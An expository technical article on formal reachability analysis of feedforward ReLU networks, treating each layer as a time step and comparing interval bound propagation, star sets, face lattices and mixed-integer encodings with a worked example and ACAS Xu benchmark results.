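# Reachability analysis of feedforward neural networks as systems with one step per layer

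## A network as a system with one step per layer

Reachability analysis of a neural network finds every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs, or at least bounds that contain all of those outputs. A feedforward network is a function made of layers applied in a fixed order. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a scalar activation function to each entry of the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(v) = max(0, v), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

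Engineers want to bound a network's output when its input is uncertain. For example, *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) checks whether sensor noise could push a network's estimate of a lithium-ion battery's remaining charge, or of a turbine engine's remaining life, outside its permissible bounds. Running the network on samples cannot rule this out, because even a tiny box of inputs contains infinitely many points. Control engineers have the same problem with physical systems that start from an uncertain state, and one of their solutions is to follow a whole set of states forward in time instead of a single trajectory. Their methods carry over to networks if we treat each layer as a time step. However, a network's state can have two entries at one step and three, or three thousand, at the next. Few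 physical systems change in this way, and how well the methods carry over depends largely on this difference.

### The equation and its parts

Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, writes a network with L layers as the recursion

x(k) = Φ(W(k) x(k−1) + b(k)), for k = 1, …, L.

Here x(0) is the input and x(L) is the output. The state at layer k is the vector x(k) ∈ ℝ^{n_k} of that layer's outputs. The weight matrix W(k) has n_k rows and n_{k−1} columns, the bias vector b(k) has n_k entries, and Φ applies the activation function to each entry separately. Using a single Φ simplifies the notation, but each layer may have its own activation, and many networks that predict a number have none on the last layer. If f_k is the map that takes x(k−1) to x(k), the whole network is the composition f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1.

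A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output is enough to show all the parts:

y = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₂), with x₁ and x₂ each anywhere in [1, 2].

The example network's first weight matrix has the rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1), and its second is the single row (1, 1, −1). All biases are zero and the last layer has no activation. The dimensions are n_0 = 2, n_1 = 3 and n_2 = 1. The network maps the input (2, 1) to the hidden state (3, 1, 1) and then to the output 3.

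*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) writes a discrete-time control system in the usual form, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k). The initial state lies in a set X_0, u_k is a vector of external inputs at step k, and the goal is to compute the sequence of reachable sets up to a finite horizon H. The parts of this system correspond to the parts of a network as follows.

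| Discrete-time control system | Feedforward network |
|---|---|
| Time k | Layer index k |
| State at time k | x(k), the outputs of layer k |
| Update rule, which may change with time | f_k, with its own W(k) and b(k) |
| Initial set X_0 | Set of permitted inputs |
| Horizon H | Depth L |
| Outside input u_k at every step | None after step 0 |
| State dimension, normally fixed | n_k, which may change at every layer |

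The network receives no input after step 0, so x(0) determines the rest of the trajectory and all the uncertainty is in the input set. The weights can be treated as u_k during training, when the optimizer chooses W(1), …, W(L) much as a control engineer chooses a sequence of steering commands. A verifier receives the weights as known numbers, so they are part of the update rule. Because the weights differ from step to step, the network is a time-varying system. This alone causes little difficulty, since control theory has many results for such systems.

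The formulation is also used outside verification. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) uses the same recursion, with the input as the initial state, to shrink networks. It looks for the directions of the hidden state that the data excite and that also affect the output.

### Where the idea came from

Treating layers as time steps predates deep learning. In the 1980s, researchers noticed that backpropagation, the standard way of computing a network's gradients, is closely related to optimal control. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues retrace the argument in *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026). Training minimizes a loss under the constraint that each state follows from the one before. If we attach a vector of Lagrange multipliers to the constraint at each layer and set the derivatives to zero,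 the multipliers obey a recursion that runs from the output back to the input. This recursion is the backward pass of backpropagation.

Early work already allowed the state's dimension to change from layer to layer. *Stagewise Newton, differential dynamic programming, and neighboring optimum control for neural-network learning* (Mizutani and Dreyfus, American Control Conference, 2005) treats a multilayer network as a control problem with N stages, in which the weights between two layers are the control. When training takes one example at a time, the state at stage s is a vector of length m_s, the number of units in that layer.

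The version that later became popular is narrower because it holds the width constant. *Low-rank passthrough neural networks* (2016) describes a network as a dynamical system with an n-dimensional state over T steps, and uses two separate functions to convert the input to the state and the state to the output. In *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems* (2017), Weinan E suggested modelling functions with continuous dynamical systems, of which deep networks would be discrete versions. E also noted that a discrete system can change its dimension at any step through the shape of its matrix, but a differential equation cannot, so any lifting or projection has to happen at the start or the end.

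In the same year Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, worked this out for residual networks, in which a layer adds a correction to its own input:

y(j+1) = y(j) + h σ(K(j)ᵀ y(j) + b(j)).

This is the forward Euler method, the simplest numerical scheme for a differential equation, with step size h. The sum is defined only if y(j) and its correction have the same length, so K(j) must be square. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) then replaced the discrete layers with a network that specifies the derivative of the hidden state, and a numerical solver computes the output. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also keep their state the same size from block to block, with one map from the input to the state and another from the state to the output. In the recursion above, all of these are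 the special case in which n_k is the same n for every internal step.

### What a changing dimension takes away

Much of control theory concerns long-run behavior. A fixed point is a state x* with f(x*) = x*, and an invariant set is a set S with f(S) ⊆ S, so a trajectory that enters S never leaves. Both definitions require the states before and after a step to lie in the same space. The first layer of the example network maps the plane into three-dimensional space, so the equation f_1(x) = x has no meaning there. Long-run stability also requires infinitely many steps, but a network stops after L steps, whatever its width.

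Haber and Ruthotto give a stability condition for networks of fixed width. It requires |1 + hλ| ≤ 1 for every eigenvalue λ of each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the correction term with respect to the state. They illustrate it with ten identical layers of width 2, a tanh activation and h = 0.1. When both eigenvalues of the weight matrix are 2, nearby inputs separate quickly. When both are −2, all inputs shrink toward the origin, which is stable but erases the differences that a classifier needs. When they are ±i, the state rotates and distances are nearly preserved. The rotation strictly violates the condition, since |1 + 0.1i| is about 1.005, but near the origin this increases distances by only about 5 percent over ten layers. This analysis does not apply to the example network, because its first Jacobian has three rows and two columns, and only square matrices have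 eigenvalues.

In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) treat a network as a time-varying system to bound its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. They urge caution about this interpretation because the states of different layers usually belong to different spaces. In an image classifier, the early states are signals on a two-dimensional grid with several channels. The number of channels changes between layers, and a flattening step later turns the grid into a vector. Some of the layer maps are also linear and others nonlinear. They find the interpretation more natural when all layers are of one type, as in a fully connected network. These differences between layers limit which theorems from control theory can be applied, but the layer-by-layer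 recursion still holds, and their method depends on it.

One way to force states into a common space, described in the review *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), is to cut the network at a hidden layer chosen so that input and output have equal dimension, then feed the output back in as the next input. The resulting loop can settle to a fixed point, cycle, or behave chaotically. But each time step is then a full pass through the network, so a verifier can infer little from the repeated passes about what happens between layers within a single pass.

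Control theorists have also studied systems whose dimension varies. *On Dimension-Varying Control Systems* (2026) builds a quotient space in which vectors of different lengths can be compared. It mentions two other approaches, using a global state space with reset maps and gluing separate spaces together. One motivating example is an electric generator, which engineers may model with 2, 3, 5, 6 or 7 state variables. These models all describe the same machine, so there is a reason to compare their states. Successive layers of a trained network do not describe a common object in this way, so a distance between x(1) and x(2) would be mostly a matter of convention.

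### What survives

Layers can be composed as long as the output space of each is the input space of the next. Any run of consecutive layers is therefore itself a function, a partial network, and one can prove results about the whole network by induction over its layers. Results about a single step often need to be restated first. Meyer restated a method for systems whose map goes from ℝ^n to itself so that it applies to maps between spaces of different dimension. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) does the same with a technique for enclosing the solutions of differential equations.

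Backward recursions also work when layers have different widths. The Jacobian of layer k has n_k rows and n_{k−1} columns, so its transpose maps a vector of length n_k to one of length n_{k−1}, as a backward pass requires. In the example network at the input (2, 1), the backward pass starts with the number 1 at the output. The transpose of the second matrix turns it into (1, 1, −1). All three ReLUs are active at this input, so the transpose of the first matrix then gives (2, −1), the gradient of y. The lengths of these vectors, 1, 3 and 2, match the widths of the layers. Value functions, which assign to each state the cost still to come, obey the same type of backward recursion, with a separate function on each layer's space.

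Some notions of stability have a finite-horizon version that still applies when the state changes shape between layers. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023) measures how fast a small perturbation of the input grows or decays over the L layers. This rate, the exponent, depends on the input and equals the logarithm of the largest stretching factor of the network's Jacobian, divided by L. At (2, 1) the gradient (2, −1) has length √5, so the exponent is ln(√5)/2, about 0.40. At (1, 2) the second ReLU is off, so the gradient is (1, 0) and the exponent is 0.

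### Padding with zeros

The dimension problem is arguably cosmetic, since adding zeros turns a short vector into a long one. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues do this to simplify their notation. They take n to be the greatest width in the network and replace each layer by a map from ℝ^n to ℝ^n that applies the original layer to the first n_{k−1} entries and fills the remaining places of the output with zeros. For the example network, n = 3, and the successive states are (x₁, x₂, 0), the three hidden values, and (y, 0, 0).

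Padding the state vectors with zeros gives the network the same state dimension at every layer. At layer k, the padded network reaches the same states as the original, with zeros appended, so any bound on one reachable set also applies to the other.

Fixed points and eigenvalues can now be defined, but they are artefacts. The padded first matrix of the example network has the rows (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with eigenvalues √2, −√2 and 0. Listing the third hidden unit first, and reordering the second layer's weights to match, leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the eigenvalues to about 1.62, −0.62 and 0. A stability test based on these eigenvalues would therefore depend on how the units were numbered.

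Rows of zeros in the weight matrix are enough to keep the padding at zero under ReLU. But the logistic sigmoid, another common activation, equals 1/2 at zero, so one has to set the padding back to zero after each layer.

### Following a set through the layers

Let R_0 be the set of permitted inputs. The reachable set at layer k is everything that layer k can produce from the reachable set before it:

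R_k = f_k(R_{k−1}) = { f_k(v) : v ∈ R_{k−1} }.

Pal and colleagues define the reachable set of a network in this way, layer by layer, up to the output set R_L. If every set is exact, R_L is the set of outputs f(x) for x in R_0. Exact sets are slow to compute, though. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) states that verifying a network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. Most verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set of a simpler shape that contains the true one.

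Suppose a method picks a set B_0 that contains R_0 and then, at each layer k, a set B_k that contains f_k(B_{k−1}). Then B_k contains R_k for every k, by induction. The case k = 0 holds by the choice of B_0. If B_{k−1} contains R_{k−1}, then f_k(B_{k−1}) contains f_k(R_{k−1}), which is R_k. Since B_k contains f_k(B_{k−1}), it also contains R_k.

The argument holds even if the layers are not smooth and the dimensions change at every step. The sets can also have different shapes, such as boxes at one layer and polyhedra at the next. However, the argument does not guarantee that the sets are tight. If B_{k−1} contains points that the network never reaches, layer k maps those points forward along with the reachable ones, and a step that encloses the image of B_{k−1} cannot remove their images.

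A property can be written as a set S of acceptable outputs. If B_L lies inside S, then R_L does too, and every permitted input gives an acceptable output. If B_L lies wholly outside S, every permitted input violates the property. If B_L lies partly inside S, the test is inconclusive, because the points outside S may belong to the over-approximation B_L but not to R_L. Pal and colleagues apply the test to one time step at a time and count a network as robust at that step when the estimated lower and upper bounds both fall within the allowed bounds. For a classifier, every permitted input is classified correctly if the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score.

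A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. The induction shows that every method of this form is sound. A method is complete if, given enough time, it decides every property of the class it handles. Over-approximation by itself is not complete, because it can leave a property undecided.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Krukowski and colleagues moved their computations from Python to a C++ library that tracks rounding errors, so that their bounds hold despite rounding in the verifier. The deployed network may still round differently, because floating-point addition gives slightly different results in different orders. As *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out, a verifier evaluates each sum in its own order. If the deployed network uses another order, its output can fall outside bounds that are correct for the verifier's order.

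### Interval bound propagation

The simplest choice for B_k is a box, which consists of a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate. Interval bound propagation computes each layer's box from the previous layer's box. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) credits the method to two groups who published it in 2018, and describes it as a simple application of interval arithmetic, which goes back at least to 1958.

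Suppose the state before the layer lies between the vectors l and u. Each entry of Wx + b is a weighted sum. It is smallest when every coordinate with a positive weight sits at its lower end and every coordinate with a negative weight at its upper end. Let W⁺ hold the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then

lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

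An activation that never decreases, such as ReLU, maps the two ends of each interval to the two ends of the new interval. Each layer takes four matrix-vector products, so *IBP Regularization* puts the total computation at four evaluations of the network. Methods that carry linear bounds need a number of evaluations proportional to the input dimension.

For the example network, the sums x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ lie in [2, 4], [−1, 1] and [1, 2]. ReLU changes only the second, so the hidden intervals are [2, 4], [0, 1] and [1, 2]. The method then computes an output lower bound of 2 + 0 − 2 = 0 and an upper bound of 4 + 1 − 1 = 4. On these inputs y equals x₁ + relu(x₁ − x₂), so the true range is [1, 3], half as wide as the computed interval [0, 4].

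The output interval is too wide because the hidden box ignores that the three hidden units share the same two inputs. Each step is exact on its own. Every hidden unit reaches both ends of its interval, and the last step gives the exact range of the output over the hidden box. But an output of 4 is impossible, because it requires the first unit to equal 4, which happens only at the input (2, 2), and the third to equal 1, which happens only when x₂ = 1. An output of 0 is also impossible, because it requires x₂ to be 1 for one unit and 2 for another.

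The hidden states that the network can reach form a bent two-dimensional sheet in three-dimensional space. The sheet has no volume, while the box around it has volume 2.

The literature describes this loss of precision under two names, the dependency problem and the wrapping effect. The dependency problem arises because interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of a variable as if they could vary separately. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simple example: for x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds x − x by [−1, 1], although x − x is always 0. The wrapping effect is the precision lost when a box is used to enclose a set of another shape. The two are hard to separate in a network, because enclosing the set of reachable hidden activations in a box means that the hidden units are treated as varying separately at the next layer.

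A related loss occurs inside a single unit. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) considers a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative, like the second hidden unit here. The method allows any input in [−1, 1] to be paired with any output in [0, 1], including an input of −1 with an output of 1, although the ReLU of −1 is 0.

These losses limit which properties one can prove. The box [0, 4] is enough to prove that y never exceeds 5, but not that y is always at least 0.5, even though this is true. It is also not enough to refute the false claim that y never exceeds 2.5. Refuting that claim requires an input that violates it, such as (2, 1).

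One remedy is to cut the input set into pieces, as *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) does by bisection. Splitting x₂ at 1.5 and running the method on each half gives [0.5, 3.5] and [0.5, 3], so y is at least 0.5. This takes little computation with two inputs, but halving each of a hundred inputs once would give 2^100 boxes.

The overestimate grows with depth. If a square centred at the origin is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. Rotating that box by another 45 degrees and boxing it again gives twice the original width, although the two rotations together map the original square exactly onto itself. Krukowski and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks of random orthogonal maps, which preserve all distances, in n dimensions. Each layer multiplies the width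 of the computed box by about √(2n/π), while the exact box around the final set is wider than the original by only one such factor, however many layers there are. With n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after five layers the computed box is roughly 4,000 times too wide in every dimension.

Their theorem covers linear layers of constant width, and a trained ReLU network may behave better. However, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* reports that the bounds often become vacuous on deep networks. Krukowski and colleagues find interval bound propagation unsuitable for certifying networks trained in the ordinary way, but note that it has given the best results in practice when developers build the bounds into training, even though its bounds are the loosest.

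## Exact output sets of ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, a verifier can avoid the precision loss of interval bound propagation by keeping several sets per layer instead of one. Once we fix which units are on (passing their input through) and which are off (outputting zero), every layer is an affine map, and so is the whole network. If the permitted inputs form a polytope, a bounded set given by finitely many linear inequalities, then the inputs that produce one on/off pattern form a smaller polytope. The network maps each of these smaller polytopes to a polytope of outputs, and the exact output set is the union of these output polytopes.

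### Mapping, splitting and projecting

Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, compute this union one layer at a time. For each of the 2^n on/off patterns of a layer with n units, they find the part of the incoming set that produces the pattern and map that part forward. Many of these patterns never occur. Tran, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, instead go through the units and split a set only when a unit is on for part of it and off for the rest.

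The algorithm first applies the layer's weights and biases to the polytope. It then checks whether the first entry of the result changes sign over the polytope. If it does, the algorithm cuts the polytope along the hyperplane where that entry is zero. The part on the positive side stays as it is. ReLU sets the entry to zero on the negative side, which projects that part onto the hyperplane. The algorithm then repeats the step on both parts for the next unit. The order of the units affects the intermediate sets but not the final one.

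The first weight matrix of the example network maps the input square to the points (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, x₂), which form a parallelogram in the plane z₁ = z₂ + 2z₃. A wider layer raises the dimension of the state but not of the set, because an affine map cannot increase a set's dimension.

Only the second entry changes sign, along the line x₁ = x₂, so the parallelogram splits into two triangles. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, all three units are on and y = 2x₁ − x₂. The corners (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2) give 1, 3 and 2, so the range is [1, 3]. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, the projection sets the second entry to zero, so y = x₁ and the range is [1, 2]. The true output range is the union, [1, 3], whereas interval bound propagation gave [0, 4].

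The pieces also show which inputs violate a property. For example, the property that y never exceeds 2.5 fails only on the first piece, where y = 2x₁ − x₂, because y is at most 2 on the second. The counterexamples form the triangle with corners (1.75, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 1.5), excluding the edge where y equals 2.5.

Tran, Musau and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs on the square [0, 2]². Two hidden units switch inside the square and cut it into three parts. The image of one part lies inside the image of another, so they drop the contained image and keep two polyhedra. The exact range of the first output is [0, 0.5], while boxes give [0, 2.5]. The exact range of the second output is [1, 5], while boxes give [0, 5]. The paper prints the second exact range as [1, 2], which must be a slip, since its sample input (1, 1) gives a second output of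 3.

### Star sets

The cost of these operations depends on how a program stores a polytope. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), use star sets. A star set in ℝ^n has a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, v_m, and linear constraints on m coefficients α₁, …, α_m:

Θ = { c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Cα ≤ d }.

Any polytope can be described this way by setting c = 0 and using the unit vectors as the basis vectors, so that α is the point itself.

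An affine map x ↦ Wx + b turns this set into

{ (Wc + b) + α₁Wv₁ + … + α_m Wv_m : Cα ≤ d }.

The new centre is Wc + b and the new basis vectors are Wv₁, …, Wv_m. The constraints stay the same because they apply only to α, while the map acts on x. If W has three rows and two columns, the centre and basis vectors grow from two entries to three, but there are still m coefficients with the same C and d. The state dimension n_k can therefore change from layer to layer without extra work, because it is just the length of the stored vectors.

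Splitting also takes little computation. To keep the part of the star where entry i is at least zero, we add the constraint c[i] + α₁v₁[i] + … + α_m v_m[i] ≥ 0 on α. For the part where entry i is negative, the projection sets entry i of the centre and of every basis vector to zero. To check whether a split is necessary, we minimize and maximize entry i over the star. Both problems are linear programs, meaning that they optimize a linear function under linear constraints, and efficient solvers exist for them.

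The example network needs two coefficients throughout:

| Set | Centre | v₁ | v₂ | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input square | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | α₁, α₂ in [−1, 1] |
| After the first weights | (3, 0, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | the same |
| Hidden layer, second unit on | (3, 0, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | also α₁ ≥ α₂ |
| Hidden layer, second unit off | (3, 0, 1.5) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | also α₁ ≤ α₂ |
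| Output, second unit on | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | also α₁ ≥ α₂ |
| Output, second unit off | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | also α₁ ≤ α₂ |

When the second unit is on, y = 1.5 + α₁ − 0.5α₂, which has a minimum of 1 at α = (−1, −1) and a maximum of 3 at α = (1, −1).

The states can be tensors, which are arrays with any number of axes, and *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) defines a star over any space of them. For a video network, the centre is the original clip, and each basis element is a clip-shaped array that represents one way the pixels may vary. Flattening an image into a vector changes the type of the state, not just its length, but it only rearranges the entries of the centre and basis.

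### Half-spaces, vertices and face lattices

Two older methods store a polytope as a list of half-spaces, one for each inequality, or as a list of vertices. Half-spaces make cutting easy, since a cut adds one inequality, but affine maps between spaces of different dimension are harder. The parallelogram in the example needs the extra equation z₁ = z₂ + 2z₃, and for a map to fewer dimensions the program must eliminate variables. Affine maps are easy with vertices, but a cut creates new vertices, and the program must know which old ones share an edge to find them.

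The earlier polyhedron method switched between the half-space and vertex forms. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, point out that converting in either direction takes a lot of computation. For example, a box in 20 dimensions has 40 half-spaces but more than a million vertices.

Yang and colleagues instead store a face lattice, which lists all the polytope's faces, from vertices and edges up to the polytope itself, and records which faces contain which. To test whether a hyperplane cuts the polytope, the algorithm computes which side each vertex lies on. If vertices lie on both sides, every edge that crosses the hyperplane gives a new vertex, every two-dimensional face that crosses it gives a new edge, and so on in higher dimensions. The new faces inherit their containment relations from the old ones, so the algorithm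 does not need to solve linear programs.

Yang and colleagues state that an affine map moves the vertices but leaves the lattice unchanged. This is true only if the map does not flatten the polytope, whereas the last layer of the example network flattens a triangle into an interval. Their algorithm avoids this problem by storing the lattice of a piece of the *input* set, together with a matrix M and a vector d such that x(k) = M x(0) + d on that piece. It translates each hyperplane back into the input space before cutting the piece. In the example, the plane where the second hidden entry is zero becomes the line x₁ = x₂, which passes through two corners of the square and cuts it into two triangles.

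M has n_k rows and n_0 columns, so changing the layer width changes only the number of rows. A star that starts with c = 0 and unit basis vectors holds the same information, with M as its basis matrix and d as its centre. The two methods differ mainly in how they find and carry out a split. Face lattices avoid linear programs but grow quickly with the number of inputs. A box in n dimensions has 3^n faces, counting the box itself, so five inputs give 243 faces and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

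### How many pieces there can be

Each ReLU can at most double the number of pieces, so a network with N ReLUs can produce up to 2^N pieces. Tran and colleagues show that checking a property with exact stars means solving 2^N linear feasibility problems in the worst case. They add that real networks usually produce far fewer pieces.

Geometry explains part of the gap. Each unit in the first layer corresponds to a hyperplane in the input space, and n hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. With 50 units and five inputs, this is about 2.4 million, while 2^50 is about 10^15. Later layers cut these regions further, but still in d dimensions. Yang and colleagues tested a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The bound for this network is 500,501 regions, and they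 found 192,709 output sets, even though they had first cut the input range into 1,024 parts.

High-dimensional inputs remove this advantage. Tran and colleagues looked for the largest disturbance of a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit under which a network's classification provably stays the same. Exact stars found it for a network with 140 neurons but exceeded the one-hour limit on every larger network, the smallest of which had 250 neurons.

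The difficulty is not specific to polytopes. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the standard reference for this result is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). One half of the proof translates 3-SAT into network verification. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems made by such a translation. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs.

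A ReLU network with one hidden layer and two outputs can encode a 3-SAT formula. Let each input x_i lie in [0, 1], with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression relu(x_i) − 2 relu(x_i − ½) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these expressions, so it is zero only when every input is 0 or 1. For such inputs, the unit relu(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) equals 1 if the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" fails and 0 if it holds. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these clause units, so it equals 1 only when every clause holds. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the network can output (1, 0), so a fast method for deciding which outputs are reachable would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

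The other half of the proof must show that a proposed solution is easy to check. Running the network on a proposed input is an easy check only if the input has few enough digits, and real numbers can need arbitrarily many. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed that the original argument did not bound the number of digits. They proved a bound directly in an expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022). They also proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so its difficulty does not come from depth or from changes of width.

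### One star per layer

To avoid the growth in pieces, Tran and colleagues also give an approximate version that never splits. Suppose the input z of a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. The method adds a new coefficient h for the unit's output, with three constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The pairs (z, h) that satisfy these constraints form a triangle containing the graph of ReLU over the unit's input range. Each layer then has a single star, but each unit whose input can be either positive or negative adds a coefficient to it.

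In the example network z = x₁ − x₂, l = −1 and u = 1, so the last constraint is h ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The output y = x₁ + h again has the range [1, 3] under these constraints, so the approximation loses no precision at the output. The set of hidden states grows from a bent sheet to a solid with volume 1/3, compared with 2 for the interval box. In general, the approximation can leave a property undecided.

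### All layers as one constraint problem

A verifier can also skip the intermediate sets and write the whole network as one list of constraints. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, give every unit two variables, its output h and a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. If z is the weighted sum entering the unit, the constraints are

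h ≥ z, h ≤ z + Mδ, h ≥ 0, h ≤ M(1 − δ),

where M is a number larger than any value z or −z can take. With δ = 0 the constraints force h = z, and with δ = 1 they force h = 0. Adding linear constraints on the input and on the output gives a problem that has a solution exactly when some permitted input produces an output of the specified kind.

Lomuscio and Maganti call this a linear program, but it is a *mixed-integer* linear program because δ must be an integer. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for mixed-integer ones. A solver may still have to try many combinations of switches, that is, many on/off patterns.

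The example network needs only one switch, and M = 1 is large enough. To check whether y can reach 2.5, the solver tries δ = 0 and finds (2, 1). To check whether y can reach 3.5, it has to rule out both values of δ. Solvers speed up this search by first letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. With M = 1, this relaxation gives the triangle of the approximate star, and y is at most 3. With M = 10, the relaxed bound rises to 7.5, so an M larger than necessary loosens the bound and slows the search.

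Changes in dimension need no special treatment, since each layer has its own variables and W(k) links them to the previous layer's. However, the solver returns a yes-or-no answer with at most one example, and each new property requires a new run, whereas a program that has computed the exact output set can check many properties against it.

Lomuscio and Maganti tested controllers for small control problems. One network, with four inputs and three hidden layers of 16 units, balances a pole on a cart. They proved three properties of it, and in under a second found a state in which it pushes the cart the wrong way. The hardest query, on a network with hidden layers of 64 and 168 units, took 47 seconds. Queries on larger networks for text and digit classification took 40 and 9 seconds, but there they searched for an input they knew existed, which can be much easier than proving that none exists.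 To guard against rounding errors, they allowed small violations of the constraints between layers, usually totalling at most 10⁻⁶.

### The ACAS Xu experiments

The standard test for exact methods comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its designers trained 45 networks to replace a large lookup table. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, and five outputs that score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Ten properties specify what the scores must satisfy over given input ranges. Property 3, for example, requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score in certain situations.

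Tran and colleagues compared exact stars with Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, on 17 combinations of network and property, all of which turned out to be safe. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs by letting a ReLU's input and output disagree temporarily while it searches for a solution. On 90 processor cores, exact stars took between 6 seconds and 25 minutes and were on average 19 times faster than Reluplex. Most of this advantage came from the hardware, because Reluplex did not run in parallel. In the one case where they varied the number of cores, stars took 790 seconds on a single core and Reluplex took 653. The comparison with the older polyhedron method is fairer because both methods used 90 cores. The polyhedron method failed to finish within an hour in 7 of the 17 cases and was on average more than 70 times slower than stars.

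Approximate stars proved 16 of the 17 cases in 6 to 14 seconds each, on one core. Two looser approximations, which Tran and colleagues reimplemented in their own tool, proved 5 and 6 of the cases. For a deliberately false property of one network, the exact output set consisted of 421 stars, 60 of which reached the unsafe region. The program assembled the complete set of counterexamples from these in about a second.

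Yang and colleagues ran a broader comparison on all 45 networks and properties 1 to 4, with a limit of five hours per case. It included Reluplex, its successor Marabou, and ReluVal, which refines interval bounds by bisecting the input box. The parallel methods used eight processors. The table gives the total time in seconds over the 45 networks, with the number of unfinished cases in parentheses.

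| Property | Reluplex | Marabou | ReluVal | Exact stars | Face lattices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | >462,208 (17) | >335,933 (7) | 467 | >711,271 (31) | 31,312 |
| 2 | >153,292 (2) | >160,024 (3) | 28,019 | >370 (31) | 255 |
| 3 | 28,454 | 19,466 | 759 | 7,457 | 511 |
| 4 | 11,880 | 8,470 | 56 | 1,157 | 296 |

The low figures for stars and face lattices on property 2 are probably not full running times, because properties 1 and 2 have the same input range and a program can reuse the output sets from property 1. Over all four properties, face lattices took 32,374 seconds and ReluVal took 29,301, although ReluVal only decides whether a property holds. Face lattices were clearly faster than exact stars, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the many optimization problems that stars require. They also found that Reluplex wrongly reported a violation of property 2. That property forbids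 "clear of conflict" from having the highest score, but in the reported output its score was the lowest.

### Exact methods in 2025 and 2026

Tran and colleagues released their programs as NNV, an open-source MATLAB toolbox. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes NNV as able to propagate stars, exactly or approximately, through feedforward, convolutional, recurrent and image-segmentation networks. The 2026 version adds support for video classifiers, networks that operate on graphs, and uncertainty in the weights. It does not yet handle attention layers, so it cannot analyze transformers.

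ACAS Xu is now close to a solved benchmark. At the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. Ladner and colleagues report that nnenum, another tool based on star sets, solved 183 and gave one incorrect answer. NNV solved 177, and its new Python successor n2v solved 118.

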